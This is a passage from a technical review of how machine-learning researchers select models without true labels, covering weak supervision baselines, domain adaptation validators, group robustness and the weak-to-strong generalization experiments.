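Zhu and colleagues next asked whether those labels would have been more useful as training data. They compared COSINE, one of the strongest weakly supervised methods, which used true labels for validation, with a baseline model fine-tuned only on the same true labels. The baseline used settings fixed in advance and kept the last checkpoint after 6,000 steps, so it needed no validation labels. COSINE did better when there were fewer than five labels per class. With 10 per class, the baseline was ahead on three of the four text classification datasets, and it caught up at 10 to 20 per class on the two datasets about relations between terms. In the name-finding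 tasks, it needed 50 labelled sentences to catch up on one dataset and 400 on the other. Those 400 sentences amounted to about 0.3% of the weakly labelled sentences that COSINE had trained on.

A team with both weak and true labels can train on both, so Zhu and colleagues also took models trained on weak labels and continued training them on the true ones. With this extra step, the simplest method matched or beat the more elaborate ones, even with only five true labels per class. With 50 per class, the weak labels added less than 1% to performance on six of the eight datasets. The most useful true labels were those that contradicted the weak ones, and accuracy dropped substantially when more than about 70% of the true labels agreed with the weak ones.

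### Harder tasks and better rules

In *Stronger Than You Think*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) reproduced these results and attributed them to the datasets. Most of the older tasks had few classes, with roughly equal numbers of examples in each, and required little specialist knowledge. Some of the rules were also badly written. Their benchmark, BoxWRENCH, has five harder text classification tasks, with new or improved rules for some of them.

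They measured the *crossover point*, meaning the number of true labels at which a model trained on those labels alone catches up with weak supervision. The weakly supervised side could also continue training on the same true labels, which makes it a stronger opponent than COSINE was in the 2023 comparison. On four of six older datasets, the crossover came before 200 labels. On harder tasks it came later:

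| Task | Classes | Crossover, true labels | Average per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between chemicals and proteins, original rules | 10 | about 800 | about 80 |
| The same task, rewritten rules | 10 | about 1,600 | about 160 |
| Questions from bank customers | 77 | over 1,000 | over 13 |
| Amazon product reviews | 31 | over 1,000 | over 32 |
| Unfair clauses in online terms of service | 9 | not reached at 200 | over 22 |

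The last column, which divides the crossover by the number of classes, shows that part of the disagreement is about units. Ten labels per class means 40 labels for a news dataset with four topics but 770 for the bank questions, which have 77 categories, so a crossover above 1,000 on the bank questions is compatible with the earlier finding. The chemistry task gives the clearest evidence that good rules can make a large difference, because rewriting them roughly doubled the crossover on the same data. Zhang, Cai and colleagues also reused English rules for other languages through machine translation, and found crossovers above 1,000 labels for Chinese and Japanese and above 1,500 for Norwegian.

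Even when the crossover comes late, the advantage before it can be small. On the chemistry task with the rewritten rules, weak supervision led by 12 points of accuracy with 100 true labels, but by only half a point with 803. The table's crossover figure of 1,600 is based on F1 score, not accuracy, and is little guide to the size of the lead before that point.

The weakly supervised side also benefited from true labels that the comparison did not count. The team inspected 250 labelled examples to write rules for the Amazon reviews and 24 for the terms of service. The rules for the bank questions came from a process similar to the one for the Amazon reviews. These labels came from the training set, and the model trained only on true labels did not receive them. Adding 250 labels to its budget would move the crossovers somewhat earlier but would probably not overturn a lead that lasts past 1,000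 labels. The Amazon result is harder to check because the dataset has since been withdrawn.

### Train on the validation labels and compare

The 2023 paper and its critics disagree about when weak supervision is worthwhile, but they use the same baseline. If a method uses true labels for tuning or for deciding when to stop training, the researcher should also train a model directly on those labels, with settings fixed beforehand, and report both results. Zhu and colleagues also recommend comparing any new method that uses extra true labels with simple training on the weak labels followed by training on the true ones.

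If a method loses to this baseline, the result does not show that its unlabelled or weakly labelled data were worth using. A win shows that the method makes good use of the true labels and the other data together, but not how well it would do without true labels. In the 2025 experiments, for example, the weakly supervised models beat direct training on the bank questions, but they used the true validation labels to decide when to stop. Evidence on how they would have done without true labels comes from experiments like the earlier one with weak validation labels and random settings. An oversight experiment that used true labels for selection needs both comparisons, because the first measures whether the method was worth using and the second measures how much it depended on labels that would not be available.

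The baseline also assumes that reasonable settings are known in advance, and the medical experiments showed that borrowed settings can fail badly. A baseline may lose because its settings were poor, so its result is best treated as a minimum for what training on the labels could achieve.

### Adoption since 2025

Recent benchmark papers repeat the criticism more often than they include the baseline. In *partial-label learning*, each training example comes with several candidate labels, one of which is right. For example, a face in a news photograph might come with all the names in the caption. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms*, write that researchers tune most methods in this field on true labels, which the definition of the problem rules out. They ask why anyone who had such labels would not train on them. In their pilot experiment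 on images labelled by crowdworkers, many algorithms did better with default settings and the true labels added to the training data than with settings tuned on those labels. This held for algorithms that need little tuning, which fits the mixed results from medical imaging.

The main benchmark, with 27 algorithms and 11 datasets, introduced selection rules that need only the candidate labels. The simplest is the *covering rate*, the share of validation examples for which the model's answer is among the candidates. It overstates accuracy because a wrong answer may also be a candidate. If a model is at least 80% accurate and no wrong label has more than a 30% chance of being a candidate, the covering rate exceeds accuracy by at most 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 points, on average. If every wrong label is equally likely to be a candidate, the expected covering rate also ranks models in the same order as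 accuracy does. This ranking is no longer guaranteed when annotators confuse particular classes with one another, as real annotators tend to do.

The benchmark includes oracle selection for reference, under the limits that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz set for domain generalization. Wang, Wu and colleagues believe that unrestricted oracle selection with early stopping may be the most common selection rule in the field's papers. Under their shared protocol, many simple algorithms matched or beat more complicated ones.

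A similar problem exists in *positive-unlabelled learning*, where a model must learn to separate two classes from labelled examples of only one and a pool of unlabelled data. According to *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (2025), many methods are tuned on validation sets that contain labelled examples of the other class, though the task assumes that none are available. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama still described tuning on true labels as the norm for partial-label methods in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (August 2026), but their chapter repeats the 2025 paper's account almost word for word, so it is weak evidence of what researchers were doing in 2026.

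The most thorough recent example of model selection without labels comes from semi-supervised learning. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) evaluated four semi-supervised methods on large pretrained image models, with no labelled validation set. They ranked every combination of settings on seven measures computed from unlabelled images and chose the combination with the best average rank. An earlier study had tried several of these measures in domain adaptation. On average, the chosen combination's test accuracy was 2.6 points below the best available, compared with 8.9 points for a random choice. Combining the seven measures helped only slightly, since three of them did almost as well alone, at 2.8 points. The choice of measure still mattered, because the worst one fell 12 points short, which is worse than choosing at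 random.

With settings chosen this way, the unlabelled images often added nothing. Zhang, Mai and colleagues compared each method with fine-tuning on the labelled images alone, using two pretrained models and two parameter-efficient ways of fine-tuning them. Fine-tuning on the labelled images alone had the better average over six datasets, each with two amounts of labelled data, in 13 of the 16 comparisons. Some of that advantage may reflect the selection rule, because an imperfect choice can do more harm to a method with more settings. The result still resembles what Oliver and colleagues found seven years earlier, when a model pretrained on other labelled photographs and then fine-tuned on 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels had a lower error rate than every semi-supervised method they tested.

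## What happened in domain adaptation when models had to be chosen without target labels?

Researchers in *unsupervised domain adaptation*, who adapt models to a new kind of data for which they have no labels, have tested label-free selection on more than a million saved models. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, give the example of a classifier that names the animal in a photograph and has to do the same for drawings. The developer has labelled photographs (the *source domain*) and unlabelled drawings (the *target domain*).

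Many algorithms train on both collections at once and minimise a sum:

Total loss = error on the labelled photographs + λ × adaptation loss

The adaptation loss needs no labels. In some algorithms it grows when the model's internal features are distributed differently for photographs and drawings, and in others when its predictions for the drawings are uncertain. Too much emphasis on this loss can do harm, for instance by matching drawings of cats to photographs of dogs. The developer therefore has to choose λ, a stopping point and usually the algorithm.

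The problem assumes that nobody has labels for the drawings, so a model can't be chosen in the obvious way, by labeling some drawings and keeping whichever model does best on them. Musgrave and colleagues add that anyone who had such labels should train on them, an objection Oliver and colleagues raised in semi-supervised learning.

Most researchers used target labels to choose their models. Musgrave and colleagues examined 49 papers from leading conferences, 35 of which came with official code. In 33 of those 35, the code selected models at least partly by target labels. Only 11 of the 35 papers named their selection method, and the code matched the description in two of them. Six of the 11 named one of three established label-free methods, but the code for five of those six used target labels.

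*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes two less obvious practices. Some papers used the same fixed settings for every task in a dataset, and You and colleagues suspect these came from tuning on one task with target labels. More defensibly, the organisers of a large adaptation competition released a third, fully labelled domain just for selection. This works if such a domain exists and its best settings also suit the target.

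### Three ways to score a model without target labels

A *validator* is a score that developers use to rank candidate models without target labels. Three common ones are information maximization, deep embedded validation and soft neighbourhood density.

*Information maximization* (IM) uses only the model's predictions for the drawings. For each drawing, the model gives a probability to every class. The entropy H of those probabilities is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally. The score is

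IM = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

With two classes, a model that confidently labels half the drawings cats and half dogs scores 1 bit, the maximum. A model scores 0 if it confidently labels every drawing a cat, or if it gives every drawing a 50% chance of each class. Choosing models by IM therefore relies on confident answers tending to be right and the classes being about equally common. If 90% of the drawings show cats, a perfect model scores only 0.47 bits, less than a model that splits the drawings evenly by confidently mislabeling many of the cats.

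*Deep embedded validation* (DEV), which You and colleagues introduced, estimates the error on drawings from the error on photographs. It gives more weight to photographs that resemble drawings:

1. Hold out some labelled photographs and measure the model's loss on each.
2. Train a small classifier to tell photographs from drawings, using the model's internal features.
3. Weight each held-out photograph by the odds that this classifier gives to its being a drawing, adjusted for the sizes of the two collections.
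4. Average the weighted losses.
5. Correct the average for chance variation in the weights, which should have a mean of 1.

Suppose a tenth of the photographs look sketch-like, but half the drawings do. Sketch-like photographs then get a weight of 5, and the others get about 0.56. If the model misclassifies 40% of sketch-like images and 10% of the rest, its unweighted error on photographs is 13%, but the weighted estimate for drawings is 25%.

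This reasoning assumes *covariate shift*, meaning that the mix of images changes but the right answer for a given image does not. It also needs photographs that resemble every kind of drawing, because no weight can make up for missing examples. You et al. argue that adaptation helps here by making the two domains' features more alike. But adaptation can also match the wrong features. If the model has matched cat drawings to dog photographs, the same features mean different animals in the two domains, and a low weighted error on photographs is misleading. The correction in step 5 can also fail because it divides by the variance of the weights, which can make the score enormous when the weights are nearly equal.

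*Soft neighbourhood density* (SND) measures how tightly the drawings cluster. In *Tune it the Right Way*, Saito, Kim and colleagues (2021) first measure how similar the model's class probabilities are for each pair of drawings. For each drawing, they turn these similarities into a probability distribution over the other drawings, in which close neighbours get nearly all the weight (a similarity of 1 counts about 55 times as much as one of 0.8). The SND score is the average entropy of these distributions. A high score means that a typical drawing has many near-identical neighbours.

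SND assumes that drawings the model places close together belong to the same class. It fails when the model gives the same output for every drawing, because all the drawings are then perfect neighbours and the score is at its highest. Saito and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest checking that the model still does well on its source training data.

IM and SND also don't depend on which name the model gives each class. If a model swapped all its "cat" and "dog" answers on the drawings, neither score would change. The model learns which name belongs to which cluster only from the labelled photographs, and neither score checks whether the names are still right for the drawings. The CCS probe described earlier has the same limitation.

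### Why no validator works without assumptions

More than one set of labels can fit the same unlabelled drawings, and the best model can depend on which set is correct. Suppose half the photographs show cats and half show dogs, and 80% of the cats and 20% of the dogs have pointed ears. In the drawings, 74% of the animals have pointed ears. The developer has an ear model, which predicts "cat" for pointed ears and "dog" otherwise, and a constant model, which always predicts "cat".

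Ears may predict the species as well in drawings as in photographs, so that 80% of pointed-eared animals are cats and 80% of the others are dogs. This is covariate shift, and the ear model is right 80% of the time and the constant model 64%. Alternatively, cats and dogs may look the same as before, but artists draw more cats. This is *label shift*. If 90% of the drawings show cats, 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of the animals again have pointed ears. The ear model is still right 80% of the time, but the constant model is right 90% of the time.

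The photographs and the unlabelled drawings are identical in both cases, so any validator must give the same ranking in both and be wrong in one. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that, without assumptions about the shift or the classifier, no method of estimating target accuracy works in every case. A method that is correct under covariate shift gives wrong estimates under label shift, and vice versa.

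Collecting more drawings would not help, because it would only measure the 74% more precisely. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this point about a related problem. It also stresses that guarantees remain possible under an assumption that links the domains, such as covariate shift, because the assumption rules out some of the possible answers. However, the target data cannot confirm the assumption. Some weak-to-strong experiments use weak labels to decide when to stop training, which similarly relies on an assumption about the weak supervisor's mistakes.

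### How much accuracy validators lose

The impossibility result covers the worst case, so validators might still do well on ordinary tasks. DEV did well in its developers' own tests. Kaichao You and colleagues adapted a classifier from computer-rendered images to photographs and chose among combinations of five learning rates and five values of another setting. The model DEV chose reached 72.4% accuracy, compared with 72.6% for oracle selection and 66.4% for selection by plain source error.

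Musgrave and colleagues tried a much wider range of settings, with 100 random combinations per algorithm for each task. They collected 1.36 million records across 11 tasks, each with a validation score and the model's true target accuracy. On all six tasks from a 31-class dataset of office objects, both DEV and SND chose models with 3.2% accuracy, or 1 in 31, which is the balanced accuracy of a model that gives every image the same answer.

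Discarding models whose source accuracy had dropped below 98% of the unadapted model's source accuracy prevented DEV's failure, but SND still chose models with 3.2% target accuracy. The safeguard that Saito and colleagues proposed is therefore not enough, because a model can remain accurate on the source while giving the same answer for every target example.

With this filter, and with all the algorithms' checkpoints in one pool, IM's choice fell short of the oracle's by about 14 points on average over the 11 tasks, and DEV's by about 15. These figures still depend partly on target labels, because Musgrave and colleagues set the 98% threshold by looking at the source accuracy of the models that did best on the target. They also added a reversed version of SND after seeing that high scores went with low accuracy, which a team without labels could not have done.

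These losses are large compared with the differences between algorithms. On one widely used dataset, papers from 2021 reported beating DANN, a standard older algorithm, by up to 20.3 points on a single task. When Musgrave and colleagues ran all the algorithms themselves, the largest advantage was 7.9 points. A developer would often have gained more from a better validator than from a newer algorithm.

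The follow-up, *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022), tested eight validators, in 35 variants, on a million checkpoints from 10 algorithms across 31 tasks. One of the new validators, ClassAMI, groups the images by their features and measures how well the groups agree with the model's answers. It was the best choice for three algorithms, and plain accuracy on held-out source data was best for six others. SND came last.

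Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, compared 15 validators under a stricter data split, with separate target images for adaptation, validation and testing. They found that the leading validators did better on images the model had not adapted to. V-measure, which like ClassAMI compares clusters with the model's answers, was the best validator on average. With the algorithm MCC, the models it chose averaged 69.7%, against 63.5% for the unadapted model and 72.4% for the oracle, so it closed about 70% of the gap between those two.

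Six algorithms appear in all three studies. The table gives the average number of points lost when a validator replaces the oracle within one algorithm:

| Algorithm | IM, 2021 | DEV, 2021 | SND, 2021 | Best validator, 2022 | V-measure, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATDOC (trains on provisional labels) | 10.5 | 12.4 | 22.3 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| BNM (favours confident, varied answers) | 4.7 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
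| MCC (reduces confusion between classes) | 6.4 | 3.3 | 11.6 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| DANN (makes the domains hard to tell apart) | 9.3 | 5.5 | 11.5 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| MCD (uses disagreement between classifiers) | 5.5 | 7.6 | 21.1 | 4.2 | 7.5 |
| MMD (matches feature distributions) | 8.9 | 9.6 | 20.6 | 5.0 | 1.4 |

The studies used different tasks and candidates, so the apparent progress from left to right is only suggestive. The averages also hide wide variation between tasks, and in 2021 the standard deviation was often larger than the average loss.

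The small losses in the 2022 column make selection without target labels look better than it was, for two reasons. First, Musgrave and colleagues picked the best validator for each algorithm by comparing scores with true target accuracy, which a developer could not do. Second, source accuracy often scored the unadapted model highest. On 12 tasks with photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, all six algorithms that used this validator ended up within 0.1 points of the unadapted model. Selecting by source accuracy avoided large losses by discarding the adaptation, although oracle selection shows that DANN could have added between 1 and 11 points.

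Such recommendations may not carry over well to other tasks. Musgrave and colleagues excluded a digit-recognition task, which they considered an outlier, when they chose the best validator for each algorithm. On that task, BNM with its recommended validator scored 24.8%, compared with 57.6% for the unadapted model and 63.3% for the oracle's choice.

Correlations between validation scores and accuracy were mostly weak. In the 2021 study they averaged below 0.3, even after excluding every model that did worse on the target than the unadapted one. In the 2023 study they ranged from −0.60 to 0.65, depending on the validator. A negative correlation means that models with higher scores tended to be less accurate.

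Ericsson and colleagues also tested settings in which the developer no longer has the source data, as happens when someone adapts a downloaded model. They included the unadapted model among the candidates as a safe option, but many validators did not choose it. In the worst case, a validator chose models that averaged 1.6% accuracy when the unadapted model would have given 56.5%. Validators did much better with one algorithm on photographs with artificial blur, noise and fog, where most came within about a point of the oracle's 84.8%. But on a more realistic set of shifts, the same algorithm did worse than no adaptation, whichever validator chose the model.

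### Medical images in 2026

In the most recent large study, *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) adapted diagnostic models between hospitals, patient groups and scanner types. They trained over 80,000 checkpoints using 10 algorithms, and tested 13 validators in 11 scenarios covering brain scans, chest X-rays and retinal images. Earlier studies mostly selected within one algorithm, but a hospital must also choose the algorithm, so Xiong and colleagues pooled checkpoints from different algorithms.

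The pool usually contained a good model. The oracle's choice averaged 84.5% accuracy across the 11 scenarios, close to the 87.5% of models trained on labelled target data, and it beat the unadapted model in every scenario. The best validator, which chose without target labels, averaged 78.2%, and the shortfall reached 10.6 points when the model moved from a general set of chest X-rays to children's X-rays. The best validator differed between scenarios, and Xiong and colleagues used target labels to identify it, so a hospital that had to commit to one in advance would do worse.

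Validators could also rank candidates backwards. On the same pair of image types, one validator had a rank correlation with true accuracy of 0.88 for one algorithm and −0.42 for another. ClassAMI's correlation went from 0.53 to −0.51 for the same algorithm in different scenarios. This would be expected if each validator depends on an assumption that holds only in some cases. When candidates came from several algorithms, most correlations were weak or negative. This result may be somewhat too pessimistic, because Xiong and colleagues kept only the ten checkpoints per algorithm that the validator scored highest, and even a fairly good validator will show a weak correlation among candidates with similar scores.

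Part of the gap to the oracle is probably luck too, because Xiong and colleagues apparently scored the oracle's choice on the same images they used to choose it. This inflated the oracle's score on the brain scans, where they chose among over a thousand candidates using about 100 patients. In one dataset, only about 17 of those patients had Alzheimer's disease, so classifying one of them differently changed the balanced accuracy by about 3 points. However, the largest gap was on the children's X-rays, a dataset of nearly 6,000 images, where chance should matter much less. All four network designs they tried on that task also fell short of the oracle, by 6.1 to 10.6 points.

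Xiong and colleagues tried two remedies. Averaging the predictions of the checkpoints chosen by all the validators gave 78.0%, about as good as knowing the best validator in advance. In one scenario, though, bad checkpoints lowered the result to 55.1%, compared with 74.9% for the best validator. The second remedy was to label a few target images and use them only to select the model with the highest accuracy. With 25 labeled brain scans, or 5% of the images in the other scenarios, this gave 79.5%, better on average than any of the 13 validators.

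### Ranking methods for unseen domains

In domain generalization, the developer has several labelled domains but no target data, not even unlabelled. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to compare nine algorithms under three selection rules. The first uses held-out images from the training domains. The second leaves out each training domain in turn and averages the accuracy on the missing one. The third is the oracle.

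The selection rule changed which algorithm looked better. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which the same final classifier works in every domain. One test designed for such methods uses coloured digits, where the link between colour and label changes from domain to domain. When models were selected on held-out images from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. With oracle selection, they scored 70.2% and 58.5%. A paper that reported only the oracle results would show IRM ahead by nearly 12 points, a lead that depended on the selection rule.

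Across all seven datasets, IRM scored a point lower than ordinary training under the training-domain rule and slightly higher under the oracle rule. No algorithm beat ordinary training by more than a point on average under any of the three rules.

Target labels can also enter this kind of research through routine design comparisons. Mucsányi and colleagues discuss a paper that tried several ways of suppressing a network's strongest features. Its results table reports accuracy on the domains the method is supposed to generalize to, from 79.9% for the baseline to 82.9% for the best variant, which the paper then adopted. Such tables are standard in machine learning, and few readers would think of them as tuning.

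### Group labels in the validation set

Another case involves group labels rather than target labels. An image classifier may learn to recognise waterbirds by the water behind them, and then fail on waterbirds photographed on land. Researchers studying *group robustness* measure accuracy on the worst-performing group, where a group is a combination such as "waterbird on land". Labelling the background of every training image is expensive, so several methods train without group labels.

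*Just Train Twice* (2021), a well-known example, trains a model, finds the training examples that the model gets wrong, and trains again with more weight on them. But it tunes its hyperparameters by worst-group accuracy on a small validation set that has group labels. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) notes that other methods that avoid group labels in training also rely on them for tuning. According to *Spread Spurious Attribute* (2022), this tuning is critical to those methods' worst-group performance. The method in *Spread Spurious Attribute* also trains on the group-labelled examples, much as the baselines in the previous section trained on validation labels.

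When researchers also withheld the group labels from model selection, results fell sharply. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reports that on a set of celebrity portraits, many methods that infer the groups did worse than ordinary training when average accuracy was used to decide when to stop training. Average accuracy is a poor guide because a model can raise it by relying on the background, which predicts the correct label for most images. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (2024) proposes a measure of this loss, the "Price of Unawareness". A value above 1 means that a method has lower worst-group accuracy when its developer selects models without group labels.

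Inferred groups can sometimes replace the real ones. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (2024) uses an already trained model to split the validation images into subsets, partly by how badly the model does on each image, and then selects models by their accuracy on the worst subset. It reports that this works without group labels, provided the subsets differ strongly in their mix of groups. The developer still needs class labels and has to trust that the images the model finds hard come mostly from the neglected groups, rather than being blurred or mislabelled.

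## How much do true labels add in weak-to-strong experiments?

In the best-known weak-to-strong study, using true labels to decide when to stop training added 10 to 15 percentage points of PGR on language tasks. Weak-to-strong researchers can instead choose a model using the weak supervisor's labels for the target task, an option that researchers in domain adaptation lack. These labels are good enough if the supervisor's mistakes are random, but they can lead researchers to choose the wrong model if some candidates have learned to copy those mistakes.

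### The original experiment

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. For each of 22 language datasets, they did the following:

1. Split the examples into two halves, keeping related questions together.
2. Fine-tune a small model on the true labels of one half. This model is the weak supervisor.
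3. Have the supervisor label the other half, giving a probability for each answer.
4. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on those probabilities.
5. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels, to measure the ceiling.

They also ran the experiment on chess puzzles, where the model has to find the best move, and on reward modelling, where it has to predict which of two chatbot responses a human rater preferred. The "true" label in reward modelling is therefore a human judgement.

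Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different margins. On the language tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 50%. On chess, PGR could exceed 40% when the student and supervisor were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. On reward modelling, it was usually around 10%.

### Why students improve and then get worse

A student that fitted its supervisor's labels perfectly on unlimited data would reproduce the supervisor, and its PGR would be zero. Any gain therefore depends on the student failing to learn some of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy against the true labels often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the data. The student had seen each example at most once by then, so it was learning to predict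 the supervisor's mistakes on new examples rather than memorising individual examples by repetition.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) explains both phases using small image-classifying networks. Suppose pictures of dogs can show a face, which is easy to recognise, or a tail, which is harder, or both. The supervisor recognises only faces, so it guesses when a picture shows only a tail. When a picture shows both, the supervisor labels it correctly because of the face, and the student can use that label to learn to recognise tails. The student can then classify the tail-only pictures that its supervisor could only guess at.

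Once the student gets the correctly labelled pictures right, those pictures have little further effect on it. The labels on the mislabelled tail-only pictures still conflict with its predictions, so these pictures produce larger updates, and the student begins to lose what it had learned about tails. Oh and colleagues proved that the early improvement occurs in their networks. They observed the later decline in simulations and offer this explanation for it as intuition rather than proof.

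### What stopping on true labels added

Burns and colleagues compared three stopping rules on the language tasks: keep the last checkpoint, stop when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest, or stop when accuracy on the true test labels was highest. They repeated some of these comparisons with a *confidence loss*, an extra training term that reinforces the student's own answers even when they contradict the supervisor's.

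| Experiment | Alternative to stopping on true labels | PGR added by true labels, points |
|---|---|---|
| Language tasks | Last checkpoint | 15 |
| Language tasks | Stopping on weak labels | 10 |
| Language tasks, student much larger than supervisor | Stopping on weak labels | 15 |
| The same, with the confidence loss | Stopping on weak labels | about 5 |
| Reward modelling | Last checkpoint | about 5 |

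Five points is a lot in reward modelling, where ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues also tried fine-tuning models first on the text of the chatbot responses, without the preference labels. Combined with using true labels to choose when to stop training, this raised PGR to 30–40%, which they describe as competitive with the other tasks. They don't count this kind of stopping as a valid method, and quoting the 30–40% without mentioning it would hide that the result is partly supervised.

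Some of these gains are luck, because Burns and colleagues used the same test labels to choose the checkpoint and to measure its accuracy. They note that their best accuracies may therefore be slightly too high. They took the median over many datasets, but that doesn't remove the inflation, because it affects every dataset.

The runs with the confidence loss give a rough idea of how much of the advantage was luck. Picking the best score on the test labels would have benefited from luck in those runs too, yet the total advantage was only about 5 points. If the noise was similar without the confidence loss, luck explains at most about 5 of the 15 points gained there. Most of that gain would then be real, and a team without true labels could not have obtained it by stopping on weak labels.

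The same result shows that the value of true labels depends on the training method. The confidence loss made students less prone to copy their weak supervisors' mistakes, so the exact stopping point mattered less. When a method's accuracy stays nearly level late in training, using true labels to pick the best checkpoint can raise its score only a little, so the reported score is easier to trust even if the researchers did pick it that way.

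### Other uses of true labels in the study

The main language results don't include these gains, because Burns and colleagues used weak labels to decide when to stop training in those experiments. They didn't use early stopping in the main chess and reward modelling experiments. True labels still influenced the results through tuning and repeated checks during development.

The most important of the safeguards described earlier was holding out GPT-4, the largest student. In the study's most striking result, the confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The researchers tuned only on smaller models, so they could not have got this result by trying settings on GPT-4 until one worked. The result still depends on settings they developed with true labels on similar tasks.

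"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also used true labels to find out which methods worked. The confidence loss worked best on language tasks, training through a series of intermediate-sized models worked best on chess, and extra fine-tuning on response text worked best in reward modelling. No method helped everywhere, and the confidence loss did slightly worse than ordinary training when the student was small. An appendix describes about ten other approaches, most of which brought little or no improvement. Someone facing a new kind of task without true labels would not know which of the successful methods to use. Holding out language datasets doesn't test that choice, because the held-out datasets contain the same kind of task as the ones used for development. Automated searches for weak-to-strong methods, which a later section covers, have the same problem on a larger scale.

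Label information also entered through the confidence loss itself. For each example, the loss trains the student towards a mixture of two answers:

Training target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, the student's own rounded answer is 1, and α is 0.75, the highest value used for the largest students. The target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so the student learns to answer "yes" although its supervisor gave "no" the higher probability.

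Burns and colleagues set the cut-off for rounding so that exactly half the examples in each batch count as "yes", rather than fixing it at 0.5. This builds in the assumption that the two answers are equally common. They had used the true labels to make this approximately true, by keeping equal numbers of right and wrong answers to each question and dropping examples from any class that made up more than 55% of a dataset. If 90% of the examples were really "yes", the same rule would round at least 40% of all examples to the wrong answer.

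They report that this balancing usually made little difference but helped significantly in a few cases. For unbalanced tasks, they recommend estimating the proportion of each answer from the supervisor's predictions. That needs no true labels, but it would carry over any error in the supervisor's proportions.

### When weak labels are good enough for choosing

Suppose the questions have two possible answers and the weak labels are wrong at a rate e. If those errors are unrelated to the student's, the student agrees with a weak label when both are right or both are wrong:

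Agreement = accuracy × (1 − e) + (1 − accuracy) × e = e + (1 − 2e) × accuracy

As long as e is below one half, agreement rises with accuracy. Given enough examples, weak labels then rank the candidates in the same order as true labels would, so a team can pick the best candidate without knowing e.

The only drawback of using weak labels is lower precision. When they are 70% correct, e is 0.3, so a 5-point difference in accuracy becomes a difference of only 2 points in agreement. Telling two students apart as reliably as with true labels then takes about six times as many examples (1/0.4²). This is often feasible because weak labels are easy to produce.

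A different problem arises when a student has learned the supervisor's mistakes. Consider 1,000 questions on which the supervisor is right 700 times. One student is 80% accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the supervisor. The other is an imitator that is 72% accurate:

| Questions out of 1,000 | Independent student | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor right, student right | 560 | 685 |
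| Supervisor right, student wrong | 140 | 15 |
| Supervisor wrong, student right | 240 | 35 |
| Supervisor wrong, student wrong | 60 | 265 |
| Student's true accuracy | 80% | 72% |
| Agreement with weak labels | 62% | 95% |

A team that chooses by weak labels picks the imitator by a wide margin. If the ceiling is 90%, that choice gives a PGR of 0.1 instead of 0.5. More questions would only make the team more confident in the wrong choice.

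A more general formula covers both students:

Agreement = e + (1 − 2e) × accuracy + 2c

Here c is the covariance between the student being right and the supervisor being right, which measures how much they tend to be right and wrong on the same questions. It is zero for the independent student and about 0.18 for the imitator. The imitator's lower accuracy lowers its agreement with the supervisor by 3 points, but its similarity to the supervisor raises it by 36. Weak labels still rank candidates correctly if c is the same for all of them, so the supervisor's errors don't have to be completely random. But c is likely to grow during training as the student learns to imitate the supervisor, which makes weak labels especially unreliable for deciding when to stop.

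The results of Burns and colleagues don't fit the assumption that a student's errors are independent of its supervisor's. If they were independent, agreement between the two couldn't exceed the supervisor's accuracy, and would equal it only if the student were perfect. Without the confidence loss, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. With the confidence loss, agreement fell, mainly because students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes, and in a few cases a student matched the true labels more often than the weak labels it had trained on.

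Stopping on weak labels still gave a PGR about 5 points higher than keeping the last checkpoint, judging from the 15-point and 10-point gains in the table of stopping rules. Held-out weak labels can plausibly show when a student has begun to memorise individual training examples, since memorising doesn't help it predict the supervisor's answers elsewhere. But a student that has learned the supervisor's general habits will escape detection, because those habits improve its agreement on held-out examples too. In the earlier experiments by Zhu and colleagues, where hand-written rules supplied the weak labels, choosing settings by weak labels was no better than choosing them at random. Rules may produce mistakes that are more regular and easier to copy than a fine-tuned model's.

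A team could look for disagreement instead, because a student can't beat its supervisor without sometimes contradicting it. With two possible answers, the student's lead in accuracy can't exceed the share of questions on which they disagree. The imitator disagrees on 5% of questions, so it could lead by at most 5 points, and it leads by 2. But a student can also disagree because it is worse than its supervisor, so choosing the student that disagrees most would be no safer.

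### A replication that stopped on weak labels

EleutherAI, a group that studies openly available models, repeated the experiment with a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student from different model families. It split each dataset into four parts. The supervisor trained on true labels from the first part. The student trained on the supervisor's predictions for the second, and the team used predictions for the third to decide when to stop training. The final measurement used true labels from only the fourth part.

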